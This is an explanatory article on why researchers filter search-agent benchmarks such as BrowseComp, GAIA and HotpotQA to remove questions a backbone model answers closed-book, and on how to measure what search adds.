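# Removing benchmark questions that a model can answer from memory

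## Search agents, backbone models and closed-book tests

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine and read web pages before it answers. Developers compare search agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually take a high score as a sign that an agent is good at finding information. But a language model can answer some of these questions without searching, using what it learned in training. To measure search ability, researchers therefore remove the questions a model can answer unaided, or write questions about facts too recent or obscure for it to have learned.

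*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) includes the sample question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Suppose a researcher puts it to the same model twice. The first time, the model has no tools and correctly answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba". The second time, it has a search engine, looks up the first president of Namibia, opens a page about Sam Nujoma and gives the same answer. A benchmark that records only the second run counts this as a success for the search agent, although the model could already answer the question without searching.

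The second run alone does not show whether the model took the name from the page or produced the name first and used the page to confirm it. The first run shows only that the search was unnecessary, because an agent can still follow the evidence on a question it could have answered from memory.

### The model and the agent around it

The backbone model is the language model inside an agent, considered apart from the agent's tools and instructions. The agent runs it in a loop until it gives a final answer. The backbone reads the question and writes a query, and the search tool returns a list of results. The backbone then reasons about the results in text and either opens a page or writes another query.

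*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of what search agents can answer from memory, uses a set-up typical of recent work. The agent has three tools. One searches the web and returns up to ten results with short extracts, another opens a page and summarises it with respect to a goal the model has stated, and the third runs Python code. The agent may take up to 250 steps, after which a fixed instruction forces it to give a final answer.

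A search agent's score depends on both its backbone model and its search tool. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with two search tools over the same documents. It scored 55.9% with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with a neural search model. It averaged more than twenty searches per question with each tool.

### Parametric knowledge and closed-book answering

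A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can produce from those weights without looking anything up. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without tools or supplied documents.

The term "closed-book" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They compared a system that can consult an outside source to a student in an open-book exam, and a model without one to a student who had to memorise the material beforehand. Their models, versions of Google's T5, received only the question, and the larger versions answered more questions correctly. *NanoKnow* (2026) found the same pattern in nanochat, a family of small open models. It also found that a passage containing the answer helped every model, but the relative improvement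 shrank as the models grew.

A closed-book result depends on the prompt, because a model that declines to answer may still hold the fact in its weights. *LiveBrowseComp* instructs the model to check each clue against its stored knowledge and to make its best educated guess when uncertain. *ASSISTANTBENCH* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo closed-book on realistic web tasks, with and without one worked example in the prompt. The example raised the share of tasks the model attempted from 53.6% to 89.5% and also improved its accuracy.

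### Multi-hop questions and the older question sets

A question is multi-hop when answering it takes information from more than one document. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born. A reader must first identify him as Thom Yorke, the "bridge entity" that connects the two steps, and then find his birthday. Other questions need a longer chain. To find the currency used where Billy Giles died, a reader must identify the city (Belfast), then the part of the United Kingdom it is in (Northern Ireland), and then the currency there (the pound sterling).

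Adding hops does not always make a question harder to answer by a shortcut, as a simple calculation by Trivedi and colleagues shows. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, and the hops are independent, it completes all *k* hops with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it can skip to the last hop and answer that with probability *r*, its chance of success is *r* however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.8 and four hops, the full chain succeeds about 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time does better. In the Billy Giles question, a model could guess the pound sterling from a British-sounding name without knowing where Giles died.

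Five older question sets recur in this literature, all of them built largely on Wikipedia or supplied with evidence from it. Two consist mainly of single-hop questions:

- **Natural Questions**, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), collects real, anonymised queries to Google. Annotators marked the answer on a Wikipedia page from the top search results.
- **TriviaQA**, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents per question.

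The other three are multi-hop:

- **HotpotQA** has about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote them after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- **2WikiMultiHopQA**, which Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions. Its makers generated them from templates, using Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. One asks for the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln.
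- **MuSiQue** has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, which its makers composed by chaining single-hop questions from earlier sets. Each comes with 20 paragraphs, some of them distractors, according to *ConRAG* (2026).

Most of these sets began as reading tests, in which the model receives the relevant text with the question. To test search instead, researchers withhold that text and let the agent find it. Chen and colleagues point out that language models see a lot of Wikipedia in training, which makes it an awkward source for such a test.

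### Benchmarks for browsing and for hard questions

BrowseComp, published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to write questions that a model can't answer without searching. It has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find, each with a short answer that is easy to check. Jason Wei and colleagues started each question from its answer and combined clues that only this answer satisfies.

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon et al., 2025) followed the same method for the Chinese web and ended with 289 questions. One asks for a television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou, and whose male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala six years later. The writers tried each question on Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised it if the answer appeared on any engine's first page of results. They also tried the questions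 on two AI models with web search. These checks guard against easy lookup but not against recall. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 23.2% without web access and only 7.6% with it.

BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of the BrowseComp questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Annotators checked that the collection contains the evidence for every question, and BrowseComp-Plus also adds misleading documents on related subjects. Because the collection never changes, researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, or remove the supporting documents and see how the results change.

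Two other benchmarks often appear beside these, though neither tests only search. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote the 466 questions in *GAIA* for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty. Some require a spreadsheet, an image or a calculation. An easy one asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial as listed on a US government website. The designers chose questions whose final answers should not appear in plain text in training data, but accepted that a model might have memorised a piece of evidence instead of retrieving it. GAIA gives the same credit either way.

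Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), has 2,500 questions by experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They wanted questions that a quick internet search would not answer, so an agent's score reflects reasoning and specialist knowledge at least as much as browsing. Papers on search agents often use only part of GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. The *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers 103 text-only questions from GAIA and 2,158 from Humanity's Last Exam.

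### Grading an answer

Every benchmark question has a reference answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The older sets mostly grade by exact match. A program converts the model's answer and the reference answer to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether they match. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it marks a correct answer wrong when the model words it differently from the reference.

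Roberts and colleagues read 150 of their model's answers to Natural Questions that the program had marked wrong, and found that at least 40 were right. Twenty were correct but worded differently from the reference answer. For instance, the model gave an actress's full name where the reference had "kate mulgrew". Another twenty were correct answers that the annotators had not listed. For a question about where the United States launches space shuttles, the only reference answer was "florida", and the model had named a launch complex at the Kennedy Space Center. A further 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or a source document.

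Some benchmarks relax exact-match scoring. GAIA's instructions specify how the model should format numbers and lists, so that a near-exact comparison is fair. Yoran and colleagues give partial credit for overlapping words and for numbers close to the reference. On the same answers, their best GPT-4 Turbo system scored 25.2 with partial credit and 9.9 by exact match.

Newer search benchmarks generally use a second language model to judge whether an agent's answer matches the reference answer. In *LiveBrowseComp* the judge receives the question, the agent's full response and the reference answer. It extracts the final answer from the response and decides whether it agrees with the reference, allowing for abbreviations and small numerical differences. It is told not to try to solve the problem itself. Mialon and colleagues object to grading by models in general, because it relies on a judge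 stronger than the model under test and introduces biases that are hard to see. This objection is weaker here than for essays or long reports, since a judge with a short reference answer only has to compare two phrases. The choice of judge still matters, and it can vary even within one report. Yunque used a Qwen model to grade GAIA and GPT-4o for three other benchmarks.

When a test measures what a model already knows, strict grading underestimates that knowledge and lenient grading overestimates it.

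### Counting several attempts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Search adds more variation. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that agents on GAIA work with live web results and long chains of steps, and that their success on a given question differs from run to run. Many papers therefore report results from several attempts per question, in one of two ways.

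Pass@k is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of *k* attempts. Avg@k is the model's accuracy averaged over the *k* attempts. The table shows invented results for five questions with four attempts each.

| Question | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | yes |
| B | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | yes |
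| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | yes |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

Six of the twenty attempts are correct, so avg@4 is 30%. In the same attempts, the model answers three of the five questions correctly at least once, so pass@4 is 60%.

The gap comes from questions that the model answers correctly only sometimes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *c*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a question the model answers correctly a quarter of the time, that chance is 68% with four attempts. Repeated attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. HotpotQA includes some yes/no questions, and a model that guessed at random on one would have a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

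### The basic closed-book filter

To apply a closed-book filter, a researcher gives every question in a benchmark to a language model, called the filter model, without any tools or documents. The filter model may or may not be the backbone of the agent under test. The researcher grades the filter model's answers against the reference answers, removes the questions it answered correctly, and runs the search agent on the rest.

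Yoran and colleagues applied a simple version to FanOutQA, a set of questions that require facts from many Wikipedia pages, such as the total number of employees at the world's five largest banks. They kept only questions that their closed-book model did not answer perfectly. After they also restricted the form of the answer, 31 questions remained. Other researchers filter while building a benchmark. Phan and colleagues rejected any question for Humanity's Last Exam that leading models of the time could already answer, and MuSiQue discarded single-hop questions that a model could answer without the accompanying paragraph.

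The backbone's known questions are those it answers correctly closed-book, and the rest are unknown. The labels depend on the test used. In the table above, a researcher who requires at least one right answer in four would label A, B and C known and run the agent only on D and E. A researcher who requires all four answers to be right would remove only A.

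## How often models answer without searching, and what that shows

In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* reported how six recent models performed without tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model had four attempts at every question. The share of questions a model answered correctly at least once (pass@4) ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged 38.9%.

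Kimi K2.6, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest, with 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, with 20.4% on BrowseComp.

A high closed-book score is less surprising on Humanity's Last Exam than on the browsing benchmarks, because its writers intended models to reason their way to answers unaided. Search tools raised pass@4 on Humanity's Last Exam by only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. BrowseComp is meant to test browsing, so a model that answers 44.5% of its questions closed-book has answered them without using the skill being tested.

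That 44.5% is also unusually high. *LiveBrowseComp* also gives closed-book results on BrowseComp-Plus for a partly different group of models:

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% |

The five models below MiniMax M2.5 average about 22%, half its score. A fairer summary than the headline figure is that a typical strong model of early 2026 answers between a fifth and a quarter of these questions correctly without searching.

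Some of the spread in scores may come from differences in how the models were set up to reason, since a model that can work through BrowseComp's clues before answering has an advantage. The researchers switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, left MiniMax's uncontrolled, and ran Seed 2.0 at high reasoning effort. They let the GLM and Kimi models reason at length, but cut the reasoning short if it overran and made the model answer. The results therefore rank only roughly how much the models can answer from memory, and DeepSeek's low score may understate how much it can.

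### What four attempts add

Pass@4 is usually higher than the average accuracy of a single attempt (avg@4), and it limits the range of that average. If a model answers a share *P* of the questions correctly at least once in *k* attempts, its average accuracy is between *P*/*k*, if it answered each of those questions correctly only once, and *P*, if it answered them correctly every time. MiniMax M2.5 has a pass@4 of 44.5% on BrowseComp, so its avg@4 is between 11.1% and 44.5%. For the overall mean pass@4 of 38.9%, the limits are 9.7% and 38.9%.

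Where a model falls between the limits depends on how consistent its answers are. Pass@4 gives the same credit whether a model answers correctly on all four attempts or guesses correctly on just one. It is therefore a poor measure of what a user would get by asking once, though a reasonable measure of what the model might produce from memory with some luck.

MiniMax M2.5's closed-book pass@4 on BrowseComp is 44.5%, about 61% of its 73.0% pass@4 with tools. *LiveBrowseComp* lists the model's score with tools as 60.4%, but that figure is avg@4. Comparing the closed-book score with it would overstate the share of its normal score that the model could reach from memory, putting it at about three-quarters.

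### How the rate depends on the material

As early as 2024, closed-book models could outscore web agents. Yoran and colleagues tested both on web tasks such as finding a gym with early classes near a given place. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2 with one worked example and no tools, while two web agents that used the same model scored 4.1 and 11.1.

The agents did badly mainly because they rarely finished. The better one answered 35.9% of the tasks and the other 15.5%, far fewer than the closed-book model. When the better agent answered, it was more accurate than the closed-book model (30.9 versus 24.8). Agents have improved greatly since then, so this ranking is out of date.

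That test gave partial credit for numerical answers. An answer earned 1 − log<sub>10</sub>(*r*), with a minimum of zero, where *r* is the ratio of the larger to the smaller of the model's number and the reference. An estimate of twice the true figure earned 0.70, so a model that knows roughly what things usually cost can collect a lot of partial credit without knowing any particular price. Under exact match, the closed-book score fell from 22.2 to 8.3.

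The subject of the questions matters at least as much as the scoring. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-5-mini closed-book on HotpotQA questions from KILT (a collection that ties older question sets to one copy of Wikipedia), questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and questions from LOONG about companies' annual financial filings. Level-1 LOONG questions call for a single figure, and level-2 questions require comparing up to nine companies. The right-hand column shows the same model's results with the researchers' retrieval system.

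| Questions | Number | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (from KILT) | 100 | 67% | 86% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG, level 1 | 50 | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG, level 2 | 50 | 6% | 63% |

This contrast is expected, because a model has more chances to learn a fact that appears in many places. Facts about films, musicians and politicians recur across Wikipedia and the many sites that draw on it, while a very small company's administrative expenses appear in its filing and perhaps on a few financial sites.

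The 0% on BrowseComp-Plus is harder to reconcile with the 20% to 45% in *LiveBrowseComp*, since the questions come from the same set. The two tests differ in at least three ways. The model gpt-5-mini is small, while *LiveBrowseComp* tested much larger models and gave them four attempts per question. *LiveBrowseComp* also asked for a best guess, while Chen, Bilal and colleagues told the model to reply "I don't know" when it did not know. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

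The prompt alone can greatly change how many questions a model answers from memory. In a second closed-book run, Chen, Bilal and colleagues told the model to use only the supplied text, as their normal system does, but supplied none. The model scored 0% on everything, including the HotpotQA questions. A researcher who had run only this version might have concluded that the model knew none of the answers, although it could give two-thirds of them when asked to.

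Models' scores on specialist material are not always low. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, their recent projects. A system receives the research question as it stood when the project began and must find those papers among about 191,000. In the closed-book version, a model names up to 30 earlier papers from memory. The score, Recall@20, is the share of the papers the scientists credited that appear among a system's first 20.

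On 23 projects that became papers in 2025, closed-book Recall@20 was 0.14 for GPT-4.1, 0.40 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 0.35 for a neural search tool with access to the whole collection. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they also received the title and abstract of the finished paper, which the search tool did not. The researchers also matched each title a model gave to the nearest paper in the collection, however loose the match. Even so, strong models can evidently recall enough of the computer science literature to compete with a search of it.

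### Early work on closed-book answers

In 2020, Roberts and colleagues tested models closed-book to see how much knowledge a model could store, so a high score was a good result. They fine-tuned their models on each dataset's training questions and then tested them on its held-out questions. The same year, Patrick Lewis, Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel compared the training and test questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a third dataset. They found that roughly three in ten test questions had a near-duplicate among the training questions, so a model could get those right by repeating an answer it had seen in training.

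The worry at that time was overlap within a single question set. Developers now train models on much of the public web, so a model can see a benchmark during training on any page that reproduces it. The model may also know the answer to a question even if no page reproduces the benchmark.

### Four ways to reach a correct answer

A correct closed-book answer shows that a particular model, with a particular prompt, could match the reference answer without searching, but not how it did so. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that such an answer "does not prove memorization", and treats the closed-book score as a conservative estimate of what the model knows. The score can be too low because a model may know a fact but fail to produce it. However, it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, which can make it too high.

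A model can arrive at a correct answer in at least four ways. The most discussed is contamination, where the model's training data contained the question together with its answer. This is a real possibility for BrowseComp, because *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. A model trained on web text from after the leak could have learnt the answers, and an agent could come across them during a test. The leak does not show how many of any given model's correct answers came from contamination.

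A model can also learn the answer from ordinary text that has nothing to do with the benchmark. One HotpotQA question in the test by Chen, Bilal and colleagues asks who narrated a 26-episode series featuring a British national museum. The retrieval system found none of the supporting passages, and the narrator's name appeared nowhere in the text it did return. The model still correctly answered "Michael Redgrave". It could have learned this from articles about the series or the actor, without any copy of the question.

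A model can sometimes infer an answer from the clues in the question even when the answer wasn't in its training data. *ScholarCatalyst* has the clearest evidence of this. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends in February 2026. Its closed-book Recall@20 was 0.48 on 23 projects whose papers appeared between May and August 2026, compared with 0.40 on the 2025 papers it could have seen. The later group was easier for every system, and the search tool's score also rose, from 0.35 to 0.41. So the model's lead over the search tool was about the same whether or not its training data could have included the finished papers.

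Closed-book recall did not fall for papers written after the model was trained, whose reference lists it cannot have memorised. The model must have known the older literature and judged from the description of the new project which papers would be useful. Kim and colleagues are more cautious about the results as a whole. They note that closed-book recall rises with a model's general capability, which fits memorisation and reasoning equally well.

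The last way a model can answer without searching is to guess from a small set of options. *AgentHop* (2026) tests models on four-option questions about scientific papers, so random guessing would get 25% right on average. Questions without listed options can have the same weakness. The level-2 LOONG questions name several companies and ask, for example, which had the highest revenue, so the answer must be one of those companies.

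Chen, Bilal and colleagues found that their system answered 17 of 50 level-2 questions correctly although it had retrieved only part of the evidence. In 12 of them, the winning company's name appeared in the retrieved text. In the other five it did not, and the model chose correctly from the names in the question. In one case, the answer depended on figures for two companies, and the model picked the right one, CirTran Corp, although the system had found neither company's figures. These answers came from runs with retrieval, but they show that a model can choose correctly from a short list of candidates without all the evidence. A closed-book prompt that demands a best guess encourages the same behaviour.

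Blind guessing probably explains little of the success on BrowseComp, where the answer could be almost any name or title. *LiveBrowseComp* includes questions in the same style about facts too recent for the models to have learnt, and every model scored below 2% on them under the same closed-book set-up. If guessing could produce many correct answers on BrowseComp, it should have done so on these questions too.

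The other routes are hard to tell apart in a single case because they can all lead to the same answer. Another HotpotQA question in the same test asks what prize a British singer's debut album won, and the model answered "Mercury Prize" without any supporting text. It may have recalled the singer and the award, or inferred that a notable prize for a British debut album is quite likely to be that one. The question has also been public since 2018, so it may have been in the model's training data.

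*REDSearcher* (2026), which presents a search agent and tests it against other models, found that several strong models kept a fair share of their accuracy without tools. It also leaves the cause open, suggesting broad knowledge from training, overlap with the benchmarks, or both, and a closed-book score cannot show which is right.

### Why checks for copied text find only one of the four

Developers often look for contamination by matching text. A program splits each benchmark question into short runs of consecutive words, known as n-grams, and searches the training data for them. If enough of them appear together in a passage, the developer can remove that passage from the training data or mark the question as contaminated. Outside researchers can rarely do this for commercial models, because the companies do not release their training data.

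The method works well for exact copies and less well for translations or paraphrases. It has little chance of finding an ordinary article that states the fact, because BrowseComp questions describe their subjects in deliberately vague terms and share few phrases with such pages. A biography might contain everything the model needed and still produce no match. If the model inferred or guessed the answer, the program has nothing in the training data to match. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that training on a very large amount of text can cover the facts a benchmark tests even if the benchmark never leaked.

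Wang and colleagues tested models on EvoBrowseComp when its questions were new, so the models could not have memorized the answers from the benchmark. Each answer also depends on information that became available after the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 still answered 9.0% of the English questions without tools. Its training data may have included some of the recent facts, or it may have inferred or guessed the answers from older clues.

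A closed-book filter catches all four kinds of success because it doesn't depend on how the model got the answer. This suits a researcher who only wants questions on which the model has to search, but it makes the filter useless for measuring contamination. If a filter removes 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, the contamination rate could be 30% or close to zero.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair a benchmark, since each cause has its own remedy:

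- If the questions have leaked, new questions about the same facts may be enough.
- If the facts are widely known, new wording will not help, and the writers need facts that are more recent or more obscure.
- If the model is guessing, the writers can drop the list of options or ask for something with many more possible answers.

Models that infer an answer from the clues in a question may not need correcting. A person who does this has not cheated, and a search agent that does it saves its user time, though the question is then a poor measure of search.

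### Yes/no questions, half-known questions and changed facts

Some questions are difficult to label as known or unknown even when the closed-book result is clear.

A filter can remove questions that a model answered correctly by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions, and the model knows none of the answers and guesses at random. A filter that gives the model one attempt at each question will remove about 50. A filter that gives it four attempts and removes a question after any success will remove about 94, and one that requires all four attempts to succeed will remove about six.

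Repeated attempts help only if the model's guesses vary. A model that tends to say "no" when unsure will give that answer in all four attempts, so even the strictest of these filters would remove the "no" questions and keep the "yes" ones. An agent with the same backbone would then be tested only on questions where its default guess is wrong. Guesses can also be biased on multiple-choice questions. *AgentHop* found that some models scored below the 25% expected from chance when they answered without tools, which suggests that plausible wrong options drew them away from the right one. A filter based on such a model would remove fewer questions than random guessing would.

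A model's memory may still help with a two-hop question that the filter keeps, because the model may know one of the two facts needed. For example, a model may know that Radiohead's singer is Thom Yorke but not know his birthday. It fails the HotpotQA question about the singer's birthday closed-book, so the filter keeps the question and the researcher labels it unknown. But an agent built on that model can put Yorke's name in its first query and needs only one search, while a model that didn't know the name would need two.

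Conversely, a model sometimes knows the last step but not an earlier one. In the test by Chen, Bilal and colleagues, the system answered 34 of the 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with only part of the evidence. For eight of these, the answer was nowhere in the retrieved text, so the model must have supplied it, despite being told to use only that text. For the other 26, the answer appeared in a retrieved passage, although the chain of evidence was incomplete. One question asks which film stars Rose McGowan and features the daughter of a character called Earl McGraw. The system correctly named *Planet Terror* after finding only one of the three supporting pieces of evidence. A model that takes such a shortcut from memory will pass the closed-book test without knowing every fact the question was meant to require.

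When a fact has changed, the filter may keep or remove a question about it. Suppose a benchmark asks who runs a company that appointed a new chief executive after the model's training data ended. If the reference answer is the new name, the model gives the old one and fails. The filter correctly keeps the question, because the agent has to search to get it right.

If a benchmark question asks for a company's chief executive and the reference answer is the previous one, a model that remembers that name will match it without searching. The filter then removes the question as known, even though the answer is outdated. This removal does some good, because otherwise an agent that searched carefully and found the current name would be marked wrong, while one that relied on memory would be marked right.

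Yoran and colleagues found that about 15% of the wrong closed-book answers they examined were out of date, and the rest were made up. They had already dropped tasks whose answers might soon change, but they judged that the answers to 41.1% of the remaining tasks could change over a period longer than a year.

Published figures for a past year can change as well. The annual filing behind one LOONG question lists a loss of $0.12 per share for the drug company AIM ImmunoTech, while the figure on the open web is a loss of $30.92. Chen, Bilal and colleagues attribute such gaps to changes in the number of shares, such as a reverse split, in which a company merges many shares into one. A web search agent that reported the $30.92 loss got no credit.

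## What counts as the agent's contribution

Benchmark questions fall into four groups, depending on whether the backbone answered correctly closed-book and whether the agent answered correctly with tools. *NoteVQA* (2026) gives the size of each group for 252 questions that people had posted online with a photograph, on subjects such as pets, plants and health. Qwen3.5, a model that can read images, answered every question twice, once without tools and once as an agent that could search for text and images.

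| | Solved with tools | Unsolved with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known closed-book | 62 | 28 | 90 |
| Unknown closed-book | 33 | 129 | 162 |
| Total | 95 | 157 | 252 |

Three numbers describe a table like this:

- *c* is the share of questions the backbone knows. Here it is 90 out of 252, or 35.7%.
- *a*<sub>K</sub> is the agent's accuracy with tools on the known questions. Here it is 62 out of 90, or 68.9%.
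- *a*<sub>U</sub> is the agent's accuracy with tools on the unknown questions. Here it is 33 out of 162, or 20.4%.

The agent's accuracy on the full set, *A*, is the average of the last two, weighted by the number of questions in each row:

*A* = *c* · *a*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − *c*) · *a*<sub>U</sub>

For *NoteVQA* this gives 37.7%. The totals were 90 correct without tools and 95 with them, but the two runs differed on 61 questions, nearly a quarter of the set. The agent gained 33 correct answers and lost 28, so the totals alone might make it seem that search made almost no difference.

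Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, with or without tools, a closed-book run and a run with tools will disagree on it half the time, and so will two closed-book runs. A researcher can estimate how much of the change is due to chance by running the closed-book test twice.

Tools can also cause an agent to lose an answer its backbone knows. Misleading pages may draw it away from the answer, or it may run out of steps before it finishes. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found that even an unnecessary tool can have this effect. Six models answered 98.2% of a set of easy questions without tools. With an unnecessary tool available, the strongest Gemini model lost about a third of its answers, and another model, Flash-Lite, declined to answer about three questions in four. A small open model lost almost none. Whether the models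 used the tool did not explain the losses.

### Three measures of gain

The simplest measure of what search adds is the raw gain, which is accuracy with tools minus closed-book accuracy on the same full set. In the notation above it is

*A* − *c* = (1 − *c*) · *a*<sub>U</sub> − *c* · (1 − *a*<sub>K</sub>)

The first term on the right counts the answers the agent gained, and the second counts the known answers it lost.

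Raw gain has a ceiling that differs between models. A model that already knows 60% of the questions cannot gain more than 40 points, however well it searches. Some researchers therefore divide the raw gain by the room left, 1 − *c*:

(*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) = *a*<sub>U</sub> − [*c* / (1 − *c*)] · (1 − *a*<sub>K</sub>)

The filtered score is the agent's accuracy on the questions that remain after filtering. It equals *a*<sub>U</sub> if the filter model is the agent's own backbone and the researcher removes exactly the questions that count as known.

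For *NoteVQA*, the raw gain is 2.0 points, the gain divided by the room left for improvement is 3.1%, and the filtered score is 20.4%. The last two differ so much because the agent missed nearly a third of the questions that the model had answered correctly from memory. They would be equal only if the agent had answered all of those questions correctly.

The pilot experiments in *LiveBrowseComp* show how the choice of measure affects a comparison between models. The table gives pass@4 on BrowseComp for two of the models.

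| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| With tools | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Raw gain | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| Room left | 55.5 points | 79.6 points |
| Gain divided by room left | 51% | 62% |

MiniMax M2.5 has the higher score with tools, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a much larger raw gain. Much of that difference arises because MiniMax could gain at most 55.5 points. Dividing each model's gain by its maximum possible gain cuts DeepSeek's lead from about 21 points to 11.

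Even that lead is uncertain, because DeepSeek took the closed-book test without step-by-step reasoning. If it could answer 30% of the questions closed-book, its gain would be 57% of the possible improvement.

These totals also do not determine the filtered scores, because they do not show how many known answers each agent lost. If both agents kept all of them, the filtered scores would be 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek. But if MiniMax kept only 87% of its known answers and DeepSeek kept all of its own, both would score 62%. A researcher needs the results for each question to tell these cases apart.

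Raw gain is the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to add search to a particular model, because it counts answers lost as well as answers gained. Dividing it by the room left makes models with different amounts of knowledge easier to compare. The filtered score comes closest of the three to measuring how well the agent finds things out, but it ignores any known answers the agent loses. The *NoteVQA* agent would have scored 20.4% on the filtered set whether it had lost 28 known answers or none. A paper that reports a filtered score should therefore also report *a*<sub>K</sub>.

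### Knowledge that remains after filtering

A closed-book filter keeps questions that the model can partly answer, such as the one about the birthday of Radiohead's singer. On the questions that remain, an agent uses its backbone's knowledge to choose search terms, decide which of ten results to open, and recognise that a page fits the clues. Two backbones that both fail a question closed-book may know very different amounts about its subject.

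*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) gives some idea of how much knowing the answer beforehand can help a search agent. The researchers ran two small open models as search agents on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. In some runs, they suggested the correct answer in the conversation before the search began. They measured recall, which here means the share of answer-containing pages that appeared in the agent's search results.

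| | Recall, no suggestion | Recall, correct suggestion | Accuracy, no suggestion | Accuracy, correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 50.4% | 57.9% | 29% | 46% |
| Nemotron (30 billion parameters) | 24.6% | 35.2% | 13% | 34% |

Having a candidate answer helped both agents find the right pages. The effect on Qwen3.5's recall may be small, because repeating its run unchanged moved recall by 5.4 points. A suggestion in the conversation also differs from a fact stored in the weights, which the model might never access.

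More surprisingly, both agents gave the right answer in fewer than half of the runs, even though it was available to them from the start. So an agent with a weak backbone may get many questions wrong that it could have answered without searching.

### Search with the supporting documents removed

An agent that mainly uses search to confirm what it already knows should struggle when the search results can't confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this on BrowseComp-Plus by removing each answer's supporting documents from the search index. Agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant documents and the benchmark's misleading ones, known as "hard negatives".

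The table shows each model's pass@4 in this test and its closed-book pass@4. The last column divides the first number by the second, which gives the highest possible value of *a*<sub>K</sub> in the blocked test. The true value is lower if the agent answered any unknown questions correctly.

| Model | Closed-book | Search with evidence removed | Most known answers it can have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
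| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 31% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 24% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. It argues that a robust agent would discount unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer when the search finds no support for it.

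The same numbers are also evidence that the agents did not just repeat what they remembered. An agent that did so would have scored about 26% whatever its search returned. These agents abandoned most of the answers they could produce from memory, so the documents they read, or failed to find, strongly affected what they said. That is a fault if the goal is the highest score, but less clearly so for someone who wants an answer backed by a source.

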